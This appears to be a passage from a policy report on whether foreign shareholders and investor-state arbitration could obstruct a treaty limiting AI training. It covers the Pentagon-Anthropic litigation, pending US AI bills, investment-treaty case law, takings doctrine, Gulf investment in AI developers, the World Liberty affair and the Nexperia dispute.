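On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one under a broader procurement law from 2018. The law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that no bad motive is necessary. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, so the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a future version would refuse a military task. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over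 Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion in detail.

The majority accepted that Anthropic's public advocacy on AI safety was protected speech, but concluded that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused a contract term. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as covering only deliberate subversion and deception, because the law lists it beside words such as "sabotage". On her reading, the law doesn't apply to a supplier that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes.

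On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Until a court changes the result, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 law, even though it lost under the other law.

Foreign shareholders had no visible part in any of this. The reasons the Pentagon gave the court were Anthropic's refusal, the company's ability to alter its models, and an executive's questions about a military operation. Several investment groups supported Anthropic in court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's list of those in the early filings includes American organisations such as the Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation, but no sovereign wealth fund.

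The Pentagon was acting as a customer and never ordered Anthropic to stop training models or selling them to others. The rulings are still useful for drafting a law to carry out a treaty. The Washington court deferred to the government where Congress had given it broad powers over national security. The California court objected when officials singled out one company for what it had said. A published limit that applied to every developer would be much easier to defend than another private letter to Anthropic.

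### Informal licensing and the bills in Congress

After June the government mostly relied on persuasion. OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and offered it first to a small group of vetted partners. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 30 September) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had agreed with the White House to adopt internal controls and independent audits. The companies were due to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

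By October the administration was also running what *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls a de facto licensing system for new models. It had not published the framework, so outsiders couldn't tell which models were covered or whether developers could still share models with other governments. Such a system may work well as long as the companies cooperate, but a treaty partner would struggle to rely on a framework that it couldn't read and that a company might lawfully ignore.

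*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills that were before Congress by 4 December 2026. Each would create a new regulator within the Commerce Department, set up testing of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive bill and would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would give the administration's informal system a legal basis. Under both bills, independent organisations would do the testing. The bills would help the United States keep a promise about releasing models, but approval before release comes too late to prevent a training run.

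The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democratic representatives and one Republican, comes closest to what a treaty on training would need. It would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use or release. It would also let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation set limits on how fast capabilities grow or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing power is such an input, so the Center could make an internationally agreed cap on it binding domestically. The Center could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

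None of this depends on who owns the company. The July version of the FRONTIER Act defines a frontier developer as any entity in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computational operations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A company owned entirely by Abu Dhabi would meet this definition as easily as one owned by its American founders.

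The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt dangerous work almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill on 1 January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028.

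## Can foreign shareholders demand compensation if a treaty halts the work?

Some foreign shareholders could demand compensation, which can make a treaty limit more expensive for a government, but they could not stop the government from imposing the limit or make it lift one. Whether they can bring a claim depends mostly on their nationality. Singaporean and South Korean investors can take the United States to arbitration, while Emirati, Qatari, Saudi and Japanese investors cannot. Even investors who can bring a claim would probably lose if the limit applied to every developer.

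### What an investment treaty gives a shareholder

In an investment treaty, governments promise to meet certain standards in how they treat each other's investors. Many free trade agreements contain a chapter that does the same. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, counted at least 2,625 agreements with such promises in force at the end of 2024. Most date from the 1990s and 2000s, when governments worded their promises loosely and gave investors broad access to arbitration.

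Three promises matter here. A government may not expropriate an investment without paying for it. This includes indirect expropriation, in which the investor still owns the asset but a government measure has destroyed most of its value. The government must also give "fair and equitable treatment", and tribunals have ruled against states under this standard for acting arbitrarily or breaking specific assurances. Finally, it may not treat a foreign investor worse than a domestic one in a similar position.

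Investor-state arbitration lets the investor enforce these promises without help from its own government. UNCTAD's *Chapter 15*, the investment chapter of the 2003 free trade agreement between the United States and Singapore, shows how it works. The investor must give 90 days' notice, wait at least six months after the events, and file within three years of learning of the breach and the loss. Each side appoints one arbitrator, and they agree on a third, who presides. The tribunal cannot suspend the measure. If the investor wins, the tribunal can award money or the return of property, but the government may always pay money instead of returning the property.

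For an expropriation, the government owes the fair market value of the investment immediately before the measure, plus interest. The valuation ignores any fall in value caused by news of the measure getting out early. For other breaches, tribunals usually compare the investor's actual position with the one it would be in if the government had kept its promise.

Under the *Barcelona Traction* rule of general international law, a fall in the value of shares is the company's loss, and the shareholder's government cannot bring a claim for it. Investment treaties depart from this rule by listing shares as protected investments. Under the Singapore agreement, an investor can claim for its own losses however small its stake, but only an investor that owns or controls the company can claim on the company's behalf. The American firm CMS owned about 29 per cent of an Argentine gas pipeline company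 when Argentina abandoned the tariff rules it had promised. In 2005 a tribunal awarded CMS $133 million under the investment treaty between the United States and Argentina.

### Who can claim against whom

The table shows the position for three home states. The status of the American and Emirati agreements comes from the *United States of America* and *United Arab Emirates* country lists in UNCTAD's treaty database.

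| Home state | Investor state | Main agreement | Arbitration open to investors? | Security exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | United Arab Emirates | Framework agreement signed 2004, not in force | No | Not applicable |
| United States | Qatar | Framework agreement signed 2004, not in force | No | Not applicable |
| United States | Saudi Arabia | Framework agreement in force since 2003 | No | Not applicable |
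| United States | Singapore | Free trade agreement in force since 2004 | Yes | Yes; each government judges what is necessary |
| United States | South Korea | Free trade agreement in force since 2012 | Yes | Yes; a tribunal must accept it once a government invokes it |
| United States | Japan | Friendship treaty of 1953 | No; only Japan itself could sue | Yes; a court can review it |
| France | United Arab Emirates | Investment treaty in force since 1995 | Yes | None |
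| France | Qatar | Investment treaty signed 1996 | Yes | None |
| France | Saudi Arabia | Investment treaty signed 2002 | Yes | None |
| China | United Arab Emirates | Investment treaty in force since 1994 | Only on the amount of compensation, unless both sides agree to more | None in its main provisions |
| China | Qatar | Investment treaty signed 1999 | Only on the amount of compensation | None |
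| China | Saudi Arabia | Investment treaty signed 1996 | Only on the amount of compensation | None |

The best-known foreign shareholders in American developers have no arbitration claim of their own. MGX, QIA and Humain come from countries whose framework agreements with the United States do little more than set up talks between officials. SoftBank's only protection is the US-Japan friendship treaty, which the Supreme Court interpreted in *Sumitomo*. Japan could take a dispute under that treaty to the International Court of Justice, as the United States did for Raytheon under a different treaty in *ELSI*, but SoftBank could not. GIC and Temasek are better placed because the US-Singapore agreement protects state-owned as well as private investors.

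A Gulf fund might try to bring a claim through a subsidiary in Singapore, Bahrain or Oman. Bahrain and Oman are the only Gulf states whose investors can take the United States to arbitration. Under the Singapore agreement, the United States can refuse protection to a company that is owned by outsiders and has no substantial business in Singapore. This rule would block a claim by a shell company, but perhaps not one by a subsidiary with staff and other investments there.

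The timing of such a move also matters. Philip Morris put its Australian business under a Hong Kong company after Australia announced plain packaging for cigarettes, then brought a claim under Australia's treaty with Hong Kong. In 2015 the tribunal dismissed the claim as an abuse of rights, because the dispute was already foreseeable when the company reorganised. Governments are now openly discussing limits on AI, so a fund that moved its shares today would invite the same objection.

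France is more exposed than the United States. Its treaty with the United Arab Emirates covers minority and indirect shareholdings and counts the governments of the individual emirates as investors (World Trade Institute [WTI] translation, *France*, 1991). Its treaties with Qatar (WTI, *France*, 1996) and Saudi Arabia (WTI, *France*, 2002) contain similar terms. All three let investors take France to ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre. ICSID hears claims from foreign nationals, not states, so a sovereign wealth fund would need to show that it had invested as a commercial business.

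The protocol to the Emirati treaty also treats restrictions on buying or transporting "means of production and operation of any kind" as obstacles to fair treatment. The negotiators probably did not have AI chips in mind in 1991, but MGX's lawyers would surely cite that clause if France limited the chips that could be installed at the large computing campus MGX plans there with Mistral. France could withdraw from the treaty with a year's notice, but existing investments would remain protected for another twenty years.

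ASML has no comparable claim over its stake in Mistral because European Union law bars this kind of arbitration between an investor from one member state and the government of another.

China agreed to arbitrate much less. Under WTI's *China* (1996), the treaty with Saudi Arabia, an investor can take China to arbitration only over the amount of compensation for an expropriation. WTI's *China* (1999), the treaty with Qatar, has the same limit. WTI's *China* (1993), the treaty with the Emirates, also allows arbitration of other disputes, but only if both sides agree. Tribunals have disagreed over whether similar clauses in other Chinese treaties also let them decide if an expropriation occurred. One tribunal decided that question in a claim against Laos, while another refused to in a claim against Mongolia. On the narrower reading, if Beijing limited Zhipu's training runs and denied that this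 was an expropriation, Prosperity7 would have to take that question to a Chinese court.

The number of possible claimants is growing. The Emirates concluded at least nine investment agreements in 2024. They have had a treaty with Britain since 1993 and signed one with Canada, where Cohere is based, in November 2025, but the Canadian treaty was not in force by mid-2026.

### Regulation for a public purpose

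Governments often pass rules that reduce the value of a business, and no treaty requires them to compensate owners for every such loss. Arbitrators have had to distinguish ordinary regulation from expropriation. *Methanex v. United States* is the leading American case.

Methanex, a Canadian company, was the world's largest producer of methanol, which is used to make the petrol additive MTBE. California found MTBE in its drinking water and in 1999 ordered the additive removed from petrol. Methanex claimed about $970 million under the North American Free Trade Agreement. In 2005 the tribunal rejected the whole claim and ordered the company to pay roughly $4 million in costs. It held that a non-discriminatory rule, made for a public purpose and with due process, is not an expropriation unless the government had specifically promised the investor that it would not regulate in that way.

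The tribunal also found that it had no jurisdiction over most of the case, because the agreement covered only measures "relating to" foreign investors or their investments. California had banned MTBE, but Methanex made only an ingredient of it. The Singapore agreement contains the same phrase. A fund that owns shares in a company subject to a training limit is more closely connected to the limit than Methanex was to the ban, but the United States would certainly raise the same objection.

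*Philip Morris v. Uruguay* shows how a treaty on the subject being regulated can help the government. Uruguay required health warnings on 80 per cent of each cigarette packet and allowed each brand to sell only one variety, so that smokers would not think a "light" version was safer. Philip Morris, whose operational headquarters were in Switzerland, claimed about $22 million under the investment treaty between Switzerland and Uruguay. In 2016 the tribunal dismissed the case and awarded Uruguay $7 million towards its legal costs.

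The arbitrators found that Uruguay had acted in good faith to protect public health. They also noted that the company's local business had stayed profitable, which made it hard to call the rules an expropriation. One arbitrator dissented in part because he thought the single-variety rule was arbitrary. The majority treated the World Health Organization's tobacco convention, which Uruguay had joined, as evidence that the measures were reasonable. A government that limited AI training under an international agreement could cite that agreement in the same way.

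Under both cases, an investor who received a specific promise may still have a claim. If an American official assured a Singaporean fund in writing that Washington would never cap training, and the fund bought its shares because of that assurance, its claim would be much stronger. Governments seeking foreign investment should be careful about what they promise in such letters.

### Security exceptions and who judges them

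Many treaties exempt measures that a government takes to protect its essential security. How much this exemption protects the government depends on its wording, above all on whether the government or the tribunal decides which measures qualify.

The treaty between the United States and Argentina exempts "necessary" measures but doesn't let the government decide for itself what is necessary. The tribunal in the CMS case rejected Argentina's argument that the exemption covered its response to the 2001 financial collapse. A year after that ruling, a tribunal hearing a claim by LG&E, another American gas investor, excused Argentina from liability for about seventeen months of the same crisis. A government relying on such a clause can't know in advance whether it will have to pay compensation.

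The Devas cases against India depended on a smaller difference in wording. In 2005 Devas, an Indian start-up with foreign backers, leased satellite capacity from Antrix, the commercial arm of India's space agency. The government cancelled the deal in 2011, saying that the armed forces and other public services needed the radio spectrum. Investors from Mauritius and Germany brought claims under separate treaties.

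The Mauritian treaty exempted action "directed to" protecting essential security. In 2016 most of the arbitrators accepted that the exemption covered the 60 per cent of the spectrum that India had set aside for military and similar uses, but held that India had expropriated the rest. In 2020 the tribunal awarded the investors about $111 million plus interest. The German treaty exempted only measures necessary for security, and in 2017 another tribunal found that India had not shown it needed to cancel the deal. Deutsche Telekom, which held about a fifth of Devas through a Singaporean subsidiary, won $93 million plus interest.

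The investors found it much harder to collect the money. India's courts wound up Devas for fraud, India resisted payment, and the claimants were still litigating in foreign courts in 2025. India never had to restore the satellite contract.

Devas matters to AI because governments often have mixed motives. If ministers defended a training limit partly as protecting jobs or helping domestic competitors, a tribunal could apply the security exception to only part of the measure, as the tribunal in the Mauritian case did. The United States is less exposed to this risk than France. Its agreement with Singapore exempts measures that the government itself considers necessary for its essential security, so a tribunal could review only whether it had invoked the clause in good faith. The US agreement with South Korea goes further and requires the tribunal to accept the exception once a government has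 invoked it.

France's treaties with Gulf states have no such clause, so France would have to rely on its general right to regulate, as Uruguay did, or on the defence of necessity under customary international law. That defence applies only if the measure was the sole way to avert a grave and imminent peril.

### What the US Constitution offers

American shareholders can't use investment treaties against their own government, but the Fifth Amendment requires it to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. If the government seized a developer's data centre, it would have to pay. A rule that only restricts how an owner uses its property is much less likely to count as a taking.

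The Supreme Court set out the usual test in *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). The company owned Grand Central Terminal and wanted to build an office tower of more than fifty storeys above it, but New York's landmarks law prevented this. The Court considered the law's economic effect on the owner, how far it upset the expectations behind the owner's investment, and the character of the government's action. It ruled for the city six to three, partly because the company could still run the station at a reasonable profit.

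Foreign owners have the same constitutional protection as American owners. In 1931 the Supreme Court held that a Russian shipping company was entitled to compensation after the United States requisitioned ships being built for it. A statute allows foreigners to bring such claims only if their own government lets Americans sue it in its courts.

American law also treats harm to a company as the company's loss, whatever its shareholders' nationality. After the government took most of the profits of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, shareholders argued that it had taken their property. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that these claims belonged to the companies. A fund whose shares fell after a training limit would probably lose for the same reason, so the developer would have to sue. If it won, all its shareholders would benefit in proportion to their holdings.

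### A $12 billion loss

Suppose a Singaporean state fund owns $30 billion of shares in an American developer worth $1.8 trillion. The United States joins a treaty that limits training, Congress passes a law to implement it, and the developer's shares fall by 40 per cent. The fund loses $12 billion but still holds shares worth $18 billion.

The developer would have to bring any *Penn Central* claim, and a 40 per cent loss would be weak support for it. The Supreme Court has upheld rules that reduced the value of land by three-quarters, and in one early case by more than 90 per cent. The developer could also keep selling its existing models. As for expectations, OpenAI and Anthropic would struggle to argue that they had never imagined a halt, because both signed the Paris Call of November 2026, in which developers undertook to build mechanisms that can shut a model down even during training.

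The character of the measure would also favour the government, which would be restricting a whole industry for public safety without taking anything for its own use. During the Second World War, the government ordered gold mines to close so that miners and equipment could go to more useful work. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the owners were owed no compensation. The case is about the closest precedent for a compulsory halt in training, and a claim over such a halt would most likely win no compensation either.

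The fund could instead file its own claim under the Singapore agreement. It would have to give up any damages claim in court over the same measure, but that claim would have little chance of success anyway. The United States could ask for an early ruling on its objections, including the security exception, and the tribunal would normally have to decide within 150 days. A limit that several governments had agreed to for security reasons fits the exception well, so the tribunal might dismiss the claim at that stage.

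If it didn't, the fund would have to prove a breach. A letter that the two governments attached to the agreement defines indirect expropriation by factors closely resembling those in *Penn Central*, and says that non-discriminatory rules protecting public welfare are not expropriations except in rare circumstances. Tribunals also tend to look for a near-total loss, and this fund would still own all its shares and could sell them at any time. In WTI's *Singapore* (2003), the preamble to the agreement recognises each country's right to regulate, which would give the arbitrators another reason to side with the government.

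Foreign shareholders would have a better argument if the facts showed discrimination. SID Directors Bulletin (2026), published by the Singapore Institute of Directors, gives the example of an American requirement that in practice affects only Singaporean-owned companies. It also suggests that investors could complain of unfair treatment if officials repeatedly refused them licences without clear reasons. A cap on every developer's training runs would avoid both problems, but an order that singled out developers with foreign shareholders would raise the first, and a licensing office that gave no reasons would raise the second.

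The size of any award would depend on why the claim succeeded. If the tribunal found an expropriation, it would start from the shares' earlier value of $30 billion and presumably subtract the $18 billion that the fund still had, leaving $12 billion plus interest. If it accepted the limit but found that officials had unfairly denied the developer time to adjust, it would award only the loss from that mistake. If the mistake caused 5 percentage points of the 40 percent fall in the shares' value, the award would be $1.5 billion.

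If the fund had, for example, a one-in-twenty chance of winning the full $12 billion, its claim would cost the United States $600 million on average. The limit would have reduced the developer's value by $720 billion, and shareholders without a treaty claim, most of them probably American, would bear nearly all of that loss. They would lobby and vote against the limit, and a government that could withstand that pressure is unlikely to abandon the limit because of the fund's claim.

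### Does the threat of a claim stop governments from regulating?

Critics of arbitration argue that governments drop or weaken good rules because they fear a claim, an effect they call regulatory chill. This effect is hard to measure because a rule that officials quietly abandon leaves little trace, but there are some convincing examples.

In 2013, New Zealand's government said it would introduce plain cigarette packaging but would wait for the legal challenges to Australia's law, which included Philip Morris's claim and a dispute at the World Trade Organization. New Zealand's parliament passed its own law in September 2016, nine months after the tribunal dismissed Philip Morris's claim. Indonesia banned open-pit mining in protected forests in 1999, but exempted thirteen companies in 2004 after foreign miners threatened arbitration. Even in Germany, a richer country, the authorities relaxed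 environmental conditions on a coal plant in Hamburg as part of a settlement with the Swedish state-owned utility Vattenfall, which had claimed €1.4 billion over them.

Other governments kept their rules despite investors' claims. Australia kept plain packaging while Philip Morris's claim was pending. Uruguay considered softening its tobacco rules, but kept them after Bloomberg Philanthropies, an American charity, helped to pay for its defence. California never brought back MTBE. The United States is particularly hard to sue successfully. As of July 2024, it had never lost an investor-state case. That month, a tribunal dismissed a $15 billion claim over the cancelled Keystone XL oil pipeline, finding that the old North American agreement no longer covered it.

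Germany's nuclear phase-out may be the best guide to what happens when a rich country shuts down an industry with foreign owners. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany ordered all its nuclear plants to close. The Swedish company Vattenfall sought several billion euros at ICSID, while German utilities sued at home, where the constitutional court ruled in 2016 that the law had to provide some compensation. In 2021 the government agreed to pay about €2.4 billion, with roughly €1.4 billion going to Vattenfall and most of the rest to the German company RWE. Compensating a foreign shareholder made the policy more expensive, but Germany also paid domestic owners and still closed its last plants in 2023.

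On this evidence, arbitration delays or softens rules mainly when a government is poor, unsure of its legal position or only half committed to the policy. Fear of a claim is a weak reason to doubt an American promise on AI and a somewhat better reason to doubt a French one. In the American case, few of the known foreign investors could bring a claim, and the security exceptions are very broad.

The negotiators of an AI treaty could remove most of the remaining risk. The Trans-Pacific Partnership, which the United States signed in 2016 but never ratified, let governments block arbitration claims against tobacco rules. An AI treaty could include a similar clause for training limits, and that clause would override older investment treaties between any two countries that joined. The United States and Singapore could also act without a new treaty, because their existing agreement lets a joint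 committee of the two governments adopt interpretations that bind every tribunal. Neither method would block claims by investors from a country that had not agreed to it. France would still owe the Emirates everything it promised in their 1991 treaty unless the Emirates also joined the AI treaty.

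## Do foreign investors make a government less willing to promise or enforce?

Foreign investors can make a government less willing to restrain its AI developers, but there is no public evidence that any government has dropped or softened a limit on AI development because a state that had invested in a developer asked it to. Foreign investors have the most influence when a developer needs its next payment from them, or when a political leader's family has taken their money. Domestic shareholders and suppliers would lose far more from a halt in development, and they have more ways to oppose it.

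### Bargaining abroad and at home

The political scientist Robert Putnam set out the standard model of this problem in a 1988 article, *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*. He described an international negotiation as two games that a government plays at once. Its negotiators bargain with other governments while also bargaining at home with the legislators, ministries and industries whose support they need to ratify the deal. Putnam used "ratify" loosely, to cover any domestic decision the deal depends on.

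Robert Putnam called the set of deals that would win enough support at home a "win-set". Two governments can agree only if their win-sets overlap. Suppose the United States and China are negotiating a cap on the computation used in a training run. Congress would accept any cap of 10^28 operations or higher, and Beijing would accept any cap up to 3 × 10^28. If lobbyists persuade Congress to insist on at least 2 × 10^28, the two sides can still agree, though probably on a looser cap. If Congress insists on at least 5 × 10^28, no deal is possible.

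A small win-set can help a negotiator, who can truthfully say that Congress would reject anything stricter. This gives negotiators a reason to exaggerate their constraints. If American officials told China that Gulf investors would never tolerate a tight cap, China should be sceptical.

Putnam also distinguished voluntary defection, in which a government breaks a promise because it would rather not comply, from involuntary defection, in which it wants to comply but can't get the necessary support at home. A president who enforced a cap loosely to please Abu Dhabi would be defecting voluntarily. If a president signed a treaty in good faith but the Senate rejected it after developers and their investors lobbied against it, the defection would be involuntary.

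Investor states have no vote in domestic politics, but Putnam argued that foreign pressure can still change what groups at home will accept. His main example was the 1978 Bonn summit, where West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise. In each country, some officials already wanted the policy but couldn't win the argument without pressure from abroad. An investor state that opposed a training limit would likewise need domestic allies, which it would easily find in the United States.

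### Developers that need the next funding round

In October 2026, seven months after raising $122 billion, OpenAI was trying to raise another $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A group of Emirati funds, including MGX, might supply up to $10 billion of it, according to *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026), but nothing was settled.

Supplying $10 billion of a $30 billion round would give the Emirati funds little leverage on its own, because that money would buy only about 0.7 per cent of OpenAI. If they refused and OpenAI had to cut its price by 10 per cent to attract other investors, existing owners would give up about 2.3 per cent of the company for the $30 billion instead of 2.1 per cent. A refusal would do much more damage if other investors took it as a warning and stayed away too.

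An investor has the most leverage before it pays. The economist Raymond Vernon noticed in the 1970s that foreign mining and oil companies lost bargaining power once they had sunk their money into a country, and called this the "obsolescing bargain". OpenAI has presumably spent much of MGX's earlier money on chips and salaries, and MGX can't ask for it back. A training cap would weaken the investor's position further, because a developer that couldn't start a larger training run would need less new money, though it would still owe payments on the data centres it had already ordered.

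Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed this kind of leverage in a memo to staff that WIRED obtained in July 2025. He wrote that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and that without it Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier. He accepted that taking the money would probably enrich dictators. He also worried that investors who hinted at joining future funding rounds would gain some "soft power", and that the largest sums might come only with conditions. He planned to seek purely financial investments and "hold firm" if the investors asked for more.

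Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers for its shares only sixteen months before the memo. Qatar's QIA joined its funding round two months after the memo, and MGX has since become a shareholder too. Amodei has kept some positions that could annoy investors who want looser export rules. At Davos in January 2026, he compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. But no Gulf investor is known to have objected, so this is a weak test of whether he would resist investor pressure. A better test would be a request that Anthropic could refuse only by losing a large investment, but no such request has been made public.

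OpenAI has become closer to Abu Dhabi. Sam Altman attended the signing of four agreements there on 2 November 2026, described in *Altman signs four Abu Dhabi deals, from permits to Mubadala investments* (Stanciuc, 2026). One covers a system that checks permit applications against government rules. Under another, OpenAI will help the state fund Mubadala analyse investments. A third is a five-year deal with a subsidiary of G42, the Emirati AI company, to bring OpenAI's models to local businesses and schools. Altman praised the Emirates for setting a "bold, global standard". *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reported that regional funds were still discussing OpenAI's new funding round.

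A week after those signings, OpenAI signed the Paris Call, which commits signatories to build shutdown mechanisms. Gulf investment did not prevent OpenAI from making that pledge, but it was too vague to harm an investor's interests. Abu Dhabi is now a customer of OpenAI as well as an investor, so OpenAI has more reason to please the emirate than the emirate's voting rights suggest.

A rival government would probably see Gulf investment as one more reason for American developers to lobby against restraint. Developers would have plenty of reasons without it, so the investment should only slightly lower the rival's confidence in an American promise.

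### Chips in return for investment

Gulf governments also bargain directly with Washington. Sheikh Tahnoon, the Emirati national security adviser who chairs MGX and G42, told President Trump about the $1.4 trillion investment pledge at the White House in 2025. That May, the administration withdrew Biden-era rules that would have capped the Emirates' chip imports. It also announced a preliminary agreement to let the country import 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42.

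The Emirates wanted American chips at least as much as the United States wanted Emirati money, and the United States used this trade to its advantage. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that American officials had approved the first shipments only after the Emirates made concrete plans to invest a matching sum in the United States. G42 did not get its own licence until November, and it covered 35,000 chips, about a third of the company's planned yearly share.

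A rival would worry about the trade of chips for investment whichever side had more bargaining power. The Biden administration had restricted these chips partly because it feared that China would gain access to them through third countries. The Democratic minority on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) complained that the new policies had substantially altered those safeguards to the Emirates' benefit. If the United States will bargain over one security restriction to attract investment, it might also bargain over a limit on AI training. But Elly Rostoum argues in her essay for CEPA that the country takes foreign money more by political choice than from financial need. If so, a different administration could choose to take less.

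### The World Liberty stake

The most serious accusation concerns President Trump's family. In 2024, Trump and his sons launched World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company, with Steve Witkoff, now Trump's Middle East envoy, and Witkoff's sons. On 16 January 2025, four days before Trump took office, an investment company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to buy 49 per cent of World Liberty for $500 million. The Wall Street Journal revealed the purchase a year later, and World Liberty confirmed it.

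In June 2026, Senate Democrats publicly alleged that UAE investments had influenced Trump policy (IANS, *US Senate Democrats allege UAE investments influenced Trump policy*, 2026). *American National Security for Sale*, by the Democratic minority staff of the Senate Banking Committee, presents their case. The staff cite press reports that Trump family entities received at least $187 million up front and the Witkoff family at least $31 million. They also say that G42's chief executive and general counsel joined World Liberty's board.

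In May 2025, World Liberty announced a second deal, in which MGX would use World Liberty's digital token, USD1, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Each USD1 token is meant to be worth one dollar, and the issuer can earn interest on the dollars it holds in reserve. Bloomberg estimated that a 4 per cent return would produce $80 million a year, of which about $30 million would go to the Trump family.

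Democratic staff on the Senate Banking Committee list ten American decisions since Trump's inauguration that benefited the Emirates. The decisions include the new chip policy, CFIUS's clearance of G42's stake in Cerebras, a $1.4 billion arms sale, the pardon of Binance's founder and MGX's share in TikTok's American business. The staff conclude that the decisions "raise the possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme, a more cautious claim than the one in their title.

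Those named in the report deny wrongdoing. A White House spokeswoman said Trump's assets were in a trust managed by his children and there were no conflicts of interest, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump family crypto firm sold major stake to UAE investment firm* (2026). World Liberty's spokesman, David Wachsman, called any link between the deal and the chip decisions "100% false" and said neither Trump nor Witkoff had taken part. A person close to Witkoff said Witkoff had been briefed on the G42 negotiations but was not involved in them. The White House counsel told CNN that Witkoff had divested from the company. G42 did not immediately respond to Fortune (2026).

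Trump said his sons were handling the business, according to The Block's *President Trump says he was unaware of $500 million UAE investment*. In November 2026, an interviewer asked him whether foreign investors were buying influence through World Liberty, and he answered "I don't know", according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Asked if Foreign Investors Are Buying Influence* (2026).

The payment came before the decisions, but showing that it caused them would require evidence that the administration would otherwise have decided differently. Several of the decisions have other plausible explanations. Nvidia had campaigned against the Biden chip rules, and many countries benefited when those rules ended. On the day the Commerce Department licensed 35,000 chips for G42, it licensed the same number for Saudi Arabia's Humain, and there are no reports that Saudi Arabia had bought into World Liberty. The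 comparison is imperfect because Saudi companies have other business with the Trump family. The staff also listed only favourable decisions and left out refusals and delays, such as G42's six-month wait for its licence.

Causation therefore remains unproven, but a payment of this size to an incoming president's family is suspicious enough to deserve an investigation with subpoena powers. One may be coming, since Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026. PressTV's *Trump’s key Arab allies brace for corruption scrutiny* (2026) relayed a report that Gulf monarchies were preparing for inquiries, but this is weak evidence that they were, because PressTV is an Iranian state outlet with reasons to embarrass both sides.

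The Wall Street Journal has since reported that Tahnoon also took 49 per cent of the Trump family's bank venture, according to The Block's *UAE ‘spy sheikh’ takes 49% stake in Trump family’s bank venture* (2026). The White House again denied any conflict of interest. Neither side had changed its position on the original deal by 26 November, when IBTimes UK published *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026).

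None of the ten decisions concerned a limit on training, and World Liberty does not develop AI. A law that barred Gulf funds from investing in OpenAI and Anthropic would not have affected this deal. The affair mainly shows that a foreign government can give a leader's family a financial interest in good relations without owning a stake in an AI developer.

A rival government would want a promise that didn't depend on the president's goodwill even if it thought there was only a one-in-five chance that Emirati money had changed American policy.

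### Pressure from foreign governments in other disputes

One of the clearest cases of a government giving way involved a foreign customer, not a shareholder. In 2006 Britain's Serious Fraud Office was investigating suspected bribery in BAE Systems' arms sales to Saudi Arabia. Saudi representatives threatened to end counterterrorism cooperation and abandon a fighter jet order if the investigation continued. The Office's director stopped the investigation that December. Britain's highest court later ruled that he was entitled to do so because of the risk to British lives.

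Britain was party to an anti-bribery convention that says relations with another state must not influence bribery investigations. Saudi Arabia nevertheless got Britain to stop enforcing treaty-based rules against a British company. It could do so because it had something that Britain couldn't easily replace.

Selling investments has been a weaker threat. In August 2018 Canada called for the release of Saudi women's rights activists. Saudi Arabia expelled the Canadian ambassador and, according to the Financial Times, told the managers of its state funds to sell their Canadian assets. Canada did not retract its criticism. When a fund sells shares, somebody else buys them, so the harm is mostly a temporary drop in price.

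### What happened when the Netherlands overrode a Chinese owner

China had a much stronger position in its dispute with the Netherlands over Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes simple chips for cars and electronics. Nexperia belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used the Goods Availability Act to take the power to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions (Government of the Netherlands, *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act*, 2025). No minister had invoked the act since 1952.

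The government said it acted because Nexperia's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, had improperly transferred money and technology to a foreign entity. Around the same time, individual board members took the company to the Enterprise Chamber, a specialist business court in Amsterdam. The court suspended Zhang and placed all but one of the company's shares with a trustee. The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act (Wbg), 6th of November 2025* (2025) states that ministers had no part in that case.

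China responded by restricting exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites. About 70 per cent of the company's shipments had come from a plant in Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. The Associated Press (2025) reported that carmakers on several continents ran low on chips and that Honda had to shut a factory in Mexico.

On 19 November, Karremans suspended the order as a "show of goodwill". China had by then agreed to let supplies resume as part of a wider truce with the United States, so the Netherlands got something in return. But it had still given up an emergency power over a foreign-owned company fifty days after taking it, following retaliation by the investor state.

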